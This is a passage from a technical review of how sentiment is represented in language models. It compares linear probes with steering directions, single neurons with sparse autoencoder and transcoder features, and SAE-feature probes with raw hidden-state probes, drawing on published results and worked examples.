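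The average is also a poor guide to sentiment in particular. Agarwal tabulates only the averages and shows the four methods' scores on each concept as a heat map. RepE's low score is hard to interpret too, since the paper describes the method in two ways and the IMDb reviews contain no natural pairs.

### Is one direction enough?

For a linear probe on the full hidden state, one direction is always enough, because a weighted sum of two linear scores is itself a linear score:

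$$a\,(w_1 \cdot h) + b\,(w_2 \cdot h) = (a w_1 + b w_2) \cdot h$$

A second direction can improve sentiment reading only if the classifier combines the two scores non-linearly. For example, a high score on the first direction might mean praise in a review of a horror film but complaint in a review of a comedy, with the second direction indicating the genre.

Agarwal tested for this by training a small neural network and a linear probe on the same mean-pooled states. On IMDb sentiment, the network's AUROC was higher than the probe's by 0.027 in Mistral-7B and by at least 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Mistral passed because its gap was below the preset cutoff of 0.03, and the other two models failed, but the difference between their gaps and Mistral's may be tiny.

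A gap of this size doesn't establish that sentiment is non-linear. If the linearity check used mean-difference directions, as the benchmark's main scores probably do, the network could have won by learning to give noisy entries less weight, which a better linear probe can also do. The paper also reports the check's results inconsistently, listing legal formality and negation density both among the concepts on which the network wins by at least 0.03 and among those on which it loses.

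A non-linear classifier could improve only slightly on a single direction, at least on short Yelp reviews. In Sadeghi and Becker's results, one direction at the last token already has an AUROC of 0.966 to 0.981, so even a perfect classifier would add at most 0.034.

For changing the model's answer, additional directions could help without any non-linearity, because one can replace several components of the hidden state at once. Tigges and colleagues tried this in Pythia-1.4b. They learned directions from toy reviews, swapped the components along them between phrases of opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The figures come from the best layer for each method:

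| Direction or subspace | Toy reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Extra dimensions didn't help. With 460 pairs of phrases from the Treebank, the drop from one dimension to two could be chance, but the drop to three is too large to be chance. The added dimensions probably captured features of the toy template. Swapping one direction left almost half of the Treebank phrases unflipped, but the swap was made in only one layer, so this doesn't prove that the remaining sentiment lies in other directions.

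Logistic regression, the best method for classifying tokens in GPT-2 small, flipped about a third as many Treebank phrases as DAS. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is inexact, but the results suggest that reading sentiment and changing the model's answer are separate tasks.

### A probe's weights and the pattern it detects

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained a closely related distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A linear probe's weights are a filter for extracting a signal from the data. The corresponding pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. The filter and the pattern can be quite different.

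Suppose the first entry of a hidden state contains sentiment plus some effect of text length, and the second entry contains only the length effect. The class averages differ by $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, both variances are 1, and the correlation within each class is 0.8. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, −0.8). A probe along this direction subtracts 0.8 times the second entry from the first, which cancels the length effect and raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the first entry alone to 0.88.

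Someone who inspected these weights might conclude that the second entry encodes negative sentiment, although positive and negative texts have the same average there. To recover the pattern, one multiplies the weights by the overall covariance $\Sigma_h$ of the hidden states. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is positive, then

$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$$

and applying this matrix to the Fisher direction gives

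$$\Sigma_h\,w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Delta\mu + c\,\Delta\mu, \qquad c = \pi(1-\pi)\,(w_{\text{Fisher}} \cdot \Delta\mu)$$

Since $c$ is a single number, the pattern is parallel to the mean difference, here (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker use this result to explain why the mean difference might be better for changing a model's output. Adding (1, −0.8) to a hidden state raises the sentiment entry but also lowers an entry unrelated to sentiment.

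### Reading sentiment and changing the output

Changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden states is known as steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested the same family of directions for reading and steering, with 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$ plus the mean difference itself. For steering, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$h + a\,\lVert h \rVert\, w$$

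where $w$ has length 1 and $a$ sets the strength. As in their sweep over depths, the effect on sentiment is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative next words after a review fragment and "Overall, the experience was".

Using the same value of $a$ for every direction would make the comparison unfair, because some directions disturb the model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured each direction's side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move. They compared all directions at the side effect that the mean difference produces at a set strength. For each direction, they tested six strengths and interpolated between the two whose side effects were closest to that level.

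Across three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction was. The upper half of the table gives the main results for sentiment. In the lower half, the probe read the steering prompt itself, as explained below.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different texts for reading and steering** | | | |
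| Best $\lambda$ for reading | $3\tau$ | $3\tau$ | $\tau$ |
| Best $\lambda$ for steering | $32\tau$ | $32\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ |
| Steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Steering effect of the chosen $\lambda$ | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| **Same texts for both** | | | |
| Best $\lambda$ for reading | $32\tau$ | $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ | $3\tau$ |
| Best $\lambda$ for steering | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | $32\tau$ to $316\tau$ | $10\tau$ to mean difference |
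| Steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Steering effect of the chosen $\lambda$ | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.99 |

Steering effects are relative to the mean difference, so 1.31 means a 31% larger effect. A range means the data can't distinguish the directions in it. For the "chosen" rows, Sadeghi and Becker picked $\lambda$ on one half of the held-out reviews and measured its effect on the other half, so the gains don't come just from picking a direction that did well by chance.

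In the main experiment, steering with the best sentiment probe works about as well as steering with the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect, although directions between the two work better. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is at or near the best probe, has only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

A simple calculation explains most of this. If only movement along $\Delta\mu$ affected the output, the relative steering effect would be

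$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

where each $a$ is the strength at which a direction reaches the allowed side effect. Near the reading end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit lets those directions push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The formula reproduces the shape of the sentiment curves well, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But it underestimates the intermediate directions (it predicts 1.19 for Qwen at $100\tau$, and the measured value is 1.51), so some movement outside $\Delta\mu$ also changes the output.

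### How stable is the difference?

In the main experiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, the best directions for reading and steering still differed in all three models, but intermediate directions no longer outperformed the mean difference in Llama and Gemma. The finding that the best reading and steering directions differ is therefore more reliable than any particular best value of $\lambda$.

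The result also held for sentiment at all ten depths in each model, although the ranges of best directions overlapped at two of these 30 points. Across both concepts, the only exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in every case when the allowed side effect was varied from a quarter of the original to four times the original.

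There is less evidence about other ways of steering. Sadeghi and Becker also rotated hidden states towards a direction instead of adding it. For sentiment, this reached the required side effect only in Gemma, where the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference than the best probe. They measured side effects only on the next word after neutral sentences, so equal scores don't guarantee equal damage to a longer reply.

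Judging a direction by only one use can be misleading. Gemma's mean-difference direction barely reads sentiment, but adding it to the hidden state roughly doubled the odds of positive words. It reads sentiment poorly because part of it is unrelated to sentiment, and hidden states vary widely along that part from review to review. Adding the direction applies the same fixed vector to every review, so the part that does track sentiment still pushes them all the same way.

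## How much sentiment does a single neuron or sparse autoencoder feature carry?

In a 2017 model trained only on product reviews, one neuron classified film reviews almost as accurately as all 4,096 together. The evidence on today's transformers is less direct, because most published scores for single neurons and sparse autoencoder features are averages over many tasks, of which sentiment is a small part. These averages suggest that the best single neuron is at least as good as the best single sparse autoencoder feature. Sentiment can be positive or negative, which may make it harder than other concepts to capture in one feature.

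### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps a single running state. The network's only task was to predict the next byte.

To classify a review, they took the state after its last byte, scaled every unit to lie between −1 and 1, and trained a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. When they checked which units contributed most, one stood out. Its final values on IMDb reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

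A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDb test reviews correctly, and a probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, a difference of about 145 reviews on the standard test set of 25,000. This shows that the other units add little to this one, but they could still contain copies of the same information. The result is therefore slightly weaker than Radford and colleagues' interpretation that the unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Testing for copies would require removing the unit and training a new probe on the rest.

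The unit also affected what the model wrote. With its value fixed at 1, the model generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and with it fixed at −1, the model generated complaints about broken products and wasted money. The unit didn't fully control sentiment, since some of the negative reviews also contained praise.

There are two reasons not to expect the same of a modern language model. The first is that the earlier model was trained only on reviews, where the writer's attitude helps predict much of the text, so a unit dedicated to it is useful. This specialisation also limited the model on Yelp, where the probe on all units levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that the model had never learned concepts such as hospitality, which matter for restaurants but not for products.

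The other reason is that an LSTM updates each unit's memory through that unit's own gates, so one can't rotate the state without changing the model. In a transformer, one can rotate the hidden state without changing the model, but not the neurons, so the neurons are the natural place to look for a counterpart to the LSTM's sentiment neuron.

### How sparse probing works

Sparse probing measures how few features a probe needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, followed a version by Kantamneni and colleagues:

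1. Run the labelled texts through the model and reduce each text to one value per feature, for example by reading the last token or averaging over tokens.
2. On the training texts, compute each feature's average for the positive class minus its average for the negative class, and rank the features by the size of this difference.
3. Keep the top $k$ features and train a logistic regression on them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried 11 penalty strengths and chose the best one on a fifth of the training texts.
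4. Measure AUROC on the test texts.
5. Repeat for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and plot the score against $k$.

One feature is nearly enough if the curve is already near its highest level at $k=1$, but if the curve keeps climbing as $k$ increases, the information is spread over several features or the ranking put the wrong ones first.

The ranking can go wrong because it doesn't account for how much a feature varies within each class. Suppose feature A averages 10 on positive texts and 8 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class, and feature B averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A ranks higher because its means differ by 2.0, compared with 0.8 for B. But if the values are normally distributed, A has an AUROC of only 0.56, while B has 0.92.

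The ranking also scores features one at a time. In the earlier example of a probe that cancels the effect of text length, the second entry had the same average in both classes, so sparse probing would rank it last, even though subtracting it raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. A poor score at small $k$ is therefore weaker evidence than a good one, because another set of $k$ features may do better.

### One-feature probes on GPT-4

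In 2024, Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of ranking features by trying every one. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each feature of an SAE and recorded the lowest loss. Each regression used the encoder's output for that feature before the activation function sets most features to zero. If the labels are evenly split, predicting a 50% probability for every example gives a loss of 0.693.

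As a baseline, the same test on individual entries of GPT-4's hidden state gave an average loss of 0.600, which is what a classifier would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 0.55. The best SAE features did better, and they improved as the SAE trained, although its training used no labels. In GPT-2 small, SAE features also did much better than the raw entries, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones.

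A rough calculation suggests that luck plays a small part in the best feature's performance, even though it was picked from 16 million, if the datasets are reasonably large. With 1,000 texts, the best of 16 million noise features would lower the loss by only about 0.015. With 100 texts, it would lower the loss by about 0.15, which is more than the raw entries improved on guessing.

One of the tasks uses Amazon reviews, but its result appears only as one curve among many. The study therefore supports a general claim about SAE features but provides little evidence about sentiment in particular. The baseline, individual entries of the hidden state, was also easy to beat because those entries are largely arbitrary coordinates. Comparing SAE features with neurons would have been a harder test.

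### Neurons against learned features

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran that harder test with transcoders instead of ordinary SAEs. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of sparse features, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Transcoder features and neurons therefore describe the same computation, but only the transcoder has to be trained separately from the model.

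In the models they tested, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i$$

Both $g_i$ and $u_i$ are weighted sums of the network's input, and $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged while pushing negative ones close to zero. The sign of $u_i$ therefore determines whether a strong activation is positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

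They used the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, which cover sentiment, headlines, facts, code, toxicity and more. The average AUROCs for five of the nine pairs of model and transcoder were:

| Model | $k=1$: neurons / transcoder | $k=4$: neurons / transcoder | $k=16$: neurons / transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.908 / 0.888 | 0.925 / 0.911 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.902 / 0.877 | 0.921 / 0.900 |
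| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.899 / 0.888 | 0.919 / 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.897 / 0.854 | 0.913 / 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.888 / 0.863 | 0.906 / 0.887 |

Neurons did better than transcoders in all nine pairs at every $k$. With one feature, neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks, depending on the pair, and transcoders did better on 6 to 18. On the rest, the two were within 0.005 of each other. Transcoders did worse despite their larger dictionaries. In Gemma 3 4B, each layer has about 262,000 transcoder features, compared with 20,480 neuron halves.

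The absolute scores are somewhat too high, because Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best layer for each task by its test score. They did this for both methods, so it should affect the comparison less. They also report a second set of averages for the same tasks at $k=1$. Most of these are lower, and they don't explain why. Neurons also score higher in this set, by 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.022 to 0.071 in the other models.

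Part of the neurons' lead may come from sparsity itself. Suppose a sparse feature is active on a share $p_+$ of positive texts and $p_-$ of negative ones, and its strength when active carries no further information. Its AUROC is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_+ - p_-}{2}$$

A sparse autoencoder feature that is active on 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones is a fairly reliable sign of praise when it appears, but its AUC is only 0.75 because the probe can't rank the many texts on which the feature is zero. A neuron that hasn't been thresholded has a graded value on every text, so it has fewer such ties.

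Another reason is that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features made up from 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model. In the layer they studied most closely, the typical copy was active only about a third as often as its neuron, which is likely to make it do worse in a one-feature probe.

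Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only neuron features reliably reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. Their results support this for a TopK transcoder but not for one with a different activation function, JumpReLU. With 262,000 features, the TopK transcoder had about 21,000 features that reappeared and 14,000 neuron features. The JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 that reappeared and only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable features were not neuron features.

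### A high score doesn't identify the concept

The tasks that transcoders consistently won involved detecting particular two-word phrases, such as "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 more tasks of this kind. The best single neurons still averaged an AUROC of 0.988, which suggests that they detect the phrases nearly perfectly. The researchers then checked which text most activated each chosen neuron or feature. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

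The neurons had separated the test examples by responding to something else that happened to differ between them. Similarly, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 on film reviews might mainly detect exclamation marks or talk of awards rather than sentiment.

Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two neurons or features and asked it which of the two a further excerpt belonged to. With the strongest-activating excerpts, the model did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features. With excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, it did worse on both, and clearly worse on neurons than on transcoder features. This advantage of learned features matters for a sentiment probe, which has to classify every review, including the many that activate a neuron only moderately.

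In these results, single neurons predict concepts at least as well on average as single learned features, and they require no extra training. This weakens the common argument that learned features must be the better basis because single features predict concepts well. The better arguments for a learned dictionary are that its features keep a clearer meaning across their full activation range and that it captures narrow concepts for which no neuron exists. Sentiment is a broad concept, so the second argument probably matters less here. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't probe SAEs trained on hidden states, so the question remains open for those.

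### Why sentiment is awkward for an ordinary SAE

An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as "mentions a living room". Sentiment runs from complaint through neutral to praise, and a single direction $d$ in the hidden state can represent this range with a signed coefficient, for instance $+2d$ for praise and $-2d$ for complaint. An SAE feature with direction $d$ can add $+2d$ to the reconstruction but not $-2d$, so complaints need a second feature with direction $-d$.

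An SAE could in principle represent both complaint and praise with one feature if the constant term of its reconstruction included $-2d$, where $d$ is the sentiment direction. The feature could then range from 0 for complaint to 4 for praise. But it would be active at strength 2 on every neutral token, and SAE training discourages features that are active all the time.

Splitting sentiment into separate praise and complaint features lowers the AUROC of a one-feature probe. For example, if a praise feature is active on 60% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, and a complaint feature has the reverse pattern, either one alone has an AUROC of 0.75. If the two are independent within each class, subtracting complaint from praise gives 0.855. A single signed feature with the same information would reach 0.855 at $k=1$. A jump between $k=1$ and $k=2$ may therefore reflect the SAE's design more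 than the way the model represents sentiment.

The 2017 sentiment neuron did not have this problem because its value ranged from −1 to 1. Gao and colleagues' probes also avoided it because they read each feature before the activation function removed negative values. Their scores could therefore be better than those of a probe on the SAE's actual features.

Neurons in modern models can also have negative activations, but a neuron's positive and negative activations don't usually represent opposites. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, the inputs that make a neuron strongly positive and those that make it strongly negative lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a neuron that is positive for praise may be negative for something unrelated. The neuron's contribution to the hidden state does reverse direction when its sign changes.

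Separate features for positive and negative sentiment can preserve information that a single signed feature loses. "Lovely but slow" contains both praise and complaint, but a signed feature would record only the balance. If the model represents the two separately, two features describe it better, so experiments are needed to determine whether a signed feature is an improvement.

There is also little evidence on how often SAEs learn such pairs. Gao and colleagues found features with nearly opposite directions among the most active ones in GPT-2 small, but these pairs concerned the position of the first token and repetitive text. In each pair, the less active feature had no recognisable meaning, and the researchers suspected a training failure. If an SAE split a sentiment axis into two features, both should be easy to interpret.

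### Features that can be negative

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) changed which features stay active by keeping the $k$ encoder values furthest from zero, with their signs, rather than the $k$ largest values, as TopK does. For example, if the encoder outputs 3.0, −4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.0, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −4.0.

Zhu and colleagues give positive and negative sentiment as an example of an axis that ordinary SAEs split up, but they demonstrate the benefit of avoiding this with a gender feature. Its activation is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

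They also ran sparse probing on 35 tasks, which include sentiment along with professions, product categories, topics and human and programming languages. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a text, which suits a signed sentiment feature because praise and complaint then offset each other. Their average scores were:

| Model and layer | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
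| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 12 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 14 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

AbsTopK is best in six of the eight settings and trails the best alternative by 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Its lead in mean score is modest, at 0.68 compared with 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.66 for TopK. The scores for GPT-2 small are close to what guessing would give on balanced tasks, so the ranking there means little.

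The comparison also doesn't directly test the two-ended problem, because most of the 35 tasks involve detecting whether a text belongs to a category, such as being in French or about a certain profession, and a one-sided feature is enough for that. The benefit for sentiment could be larger than the average, or absent. It should be largest at $k=1$, but the description of the probes doesn't include the value of $k$. A useful test would compare AbsTopK with TopK on sentiment alone, at $k=1$ and $k=2$. If splitting is the problem, TopK should match AbsTopK at $k=2$.

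### What published features respond to

The closest thing to a sentiment feature in these studies comes from a news classifier. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a BERT model that sorts articles into world news, sports, business and science. One feature was active on emotions relating to finance and economics. It is tied to one topic, which makes sense in a model trained to tell topics apart, so it might well be inactive on a film review.

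Other features are related to sentiment but don't measure it. Gao and colleagues found profanity features in GPT-2 small, and setting them to negative values made the model swear much less. Profanity is more common in angry text, but people also swear when they are delighted.

While looking for neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found one in layer 41 that responds to "apologies", "apology" and "apologize", whatever the attitude behind the words. One excerpt that strongly activates it begins "Never apologize for being the way", which sounds like encouragement.

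A feature's strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is. In Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier, one feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons but also responded weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the verb "shuttled". A feature whose top examples are all glowing film reviews could also respond weakly to text about films of any quality.

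One-feature probes will badly understate how much sentiment information a dictionary contains if it has separate positive and negative features for each topic. Suppose reviews cover ten equally common topics, and each topic has its own praise feature. This feature is active on 60% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative reviews on its topic, and never on other topics. Across all reviews, each feature is active on 6% of the positive ones and 1% of the negative ones, so its AUROC is 0.525, barely above chance. The ten praise features together would reach 0.75, and adding ten complaint features would raise this to 0.855.

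One can test whether a sentiment feature is tied to a topic by measuring it on positive and negative reviews of two unrelated things, such as films and plumbers. A general sentiment feature should separate positive from negative reviews roughly equally well for both, while a topic-bound feature will do so for only one.

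## Do probes on sparse autoencoder features beat probes on raw hidden states?

Probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually don't beat probes on raw hidden states. When Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE probes to ordinary probes and used validation data to pick the best one for each of 113 tasks, average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no clear advantage when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. Where other researchers found that SAE probes did better, the SAE probe typically used every token in the text, while the raw probe used only the last one. Few of these results concern sentiment, but those that do give no reason to expect an exception.

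### The argument on each side

An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so they can't contain any information about a review that the hidden state lacks. They usually contain less, because the SAE doesn't rebuild the state perfectly. With unlimited labelled texts, the best possible classifier on the raw state must therefore do at least as well as the best one on the features. A linear probe on the features could still beat a linear probe on the raw state, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. This lets a weighted sum of features follow a non-linear boundary in the original space, which a weighted sum of raw entries can't do. A non-linear classifier on the raw state can also follow such a boundary.

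The case for SAE features is that they may need fewer labels. Suppose positive and negative reviews lie 3 units apart in a hidden state of 3,584 entries, the size in Gemma-2-9B, and every entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 16 SAE features capture most of the difference, with the classes 2.5 units apart and the same noise. By the formula used earlier for prompted probes, a mean-difference probe has roughly these accuracies:

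| Labelled texts per class | Raw state | The right 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58% | 86% |
| 100 | 69% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 89% |

The last column assumes that someone already knows which 16 features to use. With 16 texts per class and a dictionary of 16,384 features, ranking features by their difference in average activation would mostly pick ones that differ by chance. Each useful feature would have only about a 6% chance of ranking in the top 16, compared with about 75% with 100 texts per class. So in this toy model, SAE features don't help with very few labels, clearly beat raw hidden states with a moderate number, and do worse with thousands. Real dictionaries may not show this advantage at any number of labels, for example if they split sentiment across dozens of topic-specific features.

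### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this kind of advantage in Gemma-2-9B. Three of their tasks are about positive and negative reviews: `92_glue_sst2` (SST-2), `113_movie_sent` (the Rotten Tomatoes excerpts) and `157_amazon_5star` (Amazon reviews). Three more involve detecting happiness, sadness or worry in tweets. The rest cover subjects such as headlines, programming languages and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

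All probes in the main experiments read the last token at layer 20, where probes on the raw state did best on average. For the raw state, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier, trying ten settings of each: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between classes, in dictionaries of three sizes. In preliminary runs, dictionary size made little difference, but probes improved with more features and with SAEs that keep more features active per token. Both improvements fit the idea that the sparse code loses useful information.

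The selection procedure is the most important part of the design. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probe with the highest AUROC on validation texts and recorded only that probe's AUROC on the test texts. They did this once with ordinary probes alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much adding SAE probes helps someone who has to choose a probe without seeing the test labels, as people do in practice.

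| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing (1,024 training texts, or all there were) | Validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive texts | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | The SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression |

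With only a handful of labelled texts, most probes score perfectly on the validation data, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. With the smallest training sets, the test is therefore close to a direct comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones, and the SAE probes still gave no improvement on average.

In the test with wrong labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. It isn't obvious why sparse features should be more robust here. If labels flip at random with probability $f$ in balanced classes, the measured difference between class averages is multiplied by $1-2f$. With 20% of labels wrong, 60% of the difference remains, both in the SAE features that the method has to find and in the raw hidden-state entries.

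A repeat in Llama-3.1-8B had the same overall result, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks. The findings for difficult conditions are averages and plots across all the tasks, so they don't include a precise figure for film or product reviews.

One reader of a post about the project objected that probes on even a perfect SAE might do worse than raw probes. When a single layer is used for all tasks, the model may not yet represent some concepts in a few features at that layer, while a raw probe can still combine many weakly related signals. Someone replied that the choice favours raw probes somewhat, but expected little difference. The objection is weaker for sentiment, since layer 20 is close to the middle of Gemma-2-9B, and sentiment was easiest to read from the middle layers of other models. The same reader's point about complex concepts is more relevant, because limiting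 a probe to 16 features puts it at a disadvantage if sentiment consists of many narrow ones.

### How the early gains shrank

The project's two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, were at first more optimistic about SAE probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe several apparent gains that disappeared once they tried harder to improve the baselines.

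One apparent win for SAE probes, on some very noisy datasets, came from comparing each method's best test score. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method to use. Picking the best of several SAE probes by test score gives them extra chances to win by luck, as it did for the pooled probes in the Llama study.

The other important case concerns pooling. An earlier study from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. It took each feature's maximum over all tokens and, for comparison, each raw entry's maximum. As the rotation example in the section on averaging suggests, that is a poor way to treat raw entries. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran three comparisons of their own:

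| SAE probe | Raw probe | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, by validation | Last token or learned attention, by validation | 8.7% |

Allowing the raw probe to use learned attention removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

These percentages come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60, but their detailed results list 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. That list includes none of the three review datasets, but it does include two of the tweet tasks. Logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.787 for happiness and 0.710 for sadness, while the best of the other methods reached 0.853 and 0.777. Anyone who compared a pooled SAE probe with a last-token raw probe on these tweets could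 easily credit the SAE with a gain that comes from reading more tokens.

### Why another study found the opposite

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that probes on SAE features beat both a probe on hidden states and a classifier on word counts. They used published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their tasks were mainly about safety, such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. None was sentiment analysis, though one was to classify tweets about abortion as in favour, against or neutral.

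Their preferred method adds up each feature's activations over all $n$ tokens and then keeps only whether the total exceeds 1:

$$F_j = \sum_{t=1}^{n} z_{t,j}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_j > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression then receives the list of ones and zeros. Suppose a praise feature has activations of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.4 on the four tokens of "Slow but lovely." and a complaint feature has 0.7, 0, 0 and 0. The totals are 1.2 and 0.7, and only the first passes the threshold, so the classifier receives a one for praise and a zero for complaint. The list resembles a bag of words with SAE features in place of words. In a long enough text, even a faintly active feature can pass the threshold.

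The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113 varied yes-or-no tasks | Mostly safety and user requests |
| SAE features | Usually 16 or 128 | The whole dictionary |
| Tokens read by the SAE probe | Last, or the maximum over all | The sum over all |
| Activations | Strengths | Ones and zeros |
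| Tokens read by the raw probe | Last, or learned attention over all | Last |
| Other comparisons | Four more classifiers on raw states | Word counts weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) |
| Measure | AUROC | Macro F1 |

(F1 combines two error rates, the share of flagged texts that are false alarms and the share of true cases that the classifier misses, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.)

The SAE probe's advantage seems most likely to come from the tokens each probe used. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE probe the entire text and the raw probe one token. Toxicity often sits in a single phrase in the middle of a message, which favours a method that uses the whole text. They didn't test a mean-pooled or learned attention probe on the raw states, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the dictionary and how much from pooling.

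Turning activations into ones and zeros probably doesn't explain the disagreement, although the evidence isn't conclusive. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried it with the same threshold, their SAE probes got worse. But they applied the threshold to each feature's maximum and kept 128 features. In the toy review above, the praise feature's maximum is 0.8, so their version would have dropped it. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the task and the method of choosing features may account for the disagreement, and both remain possible.

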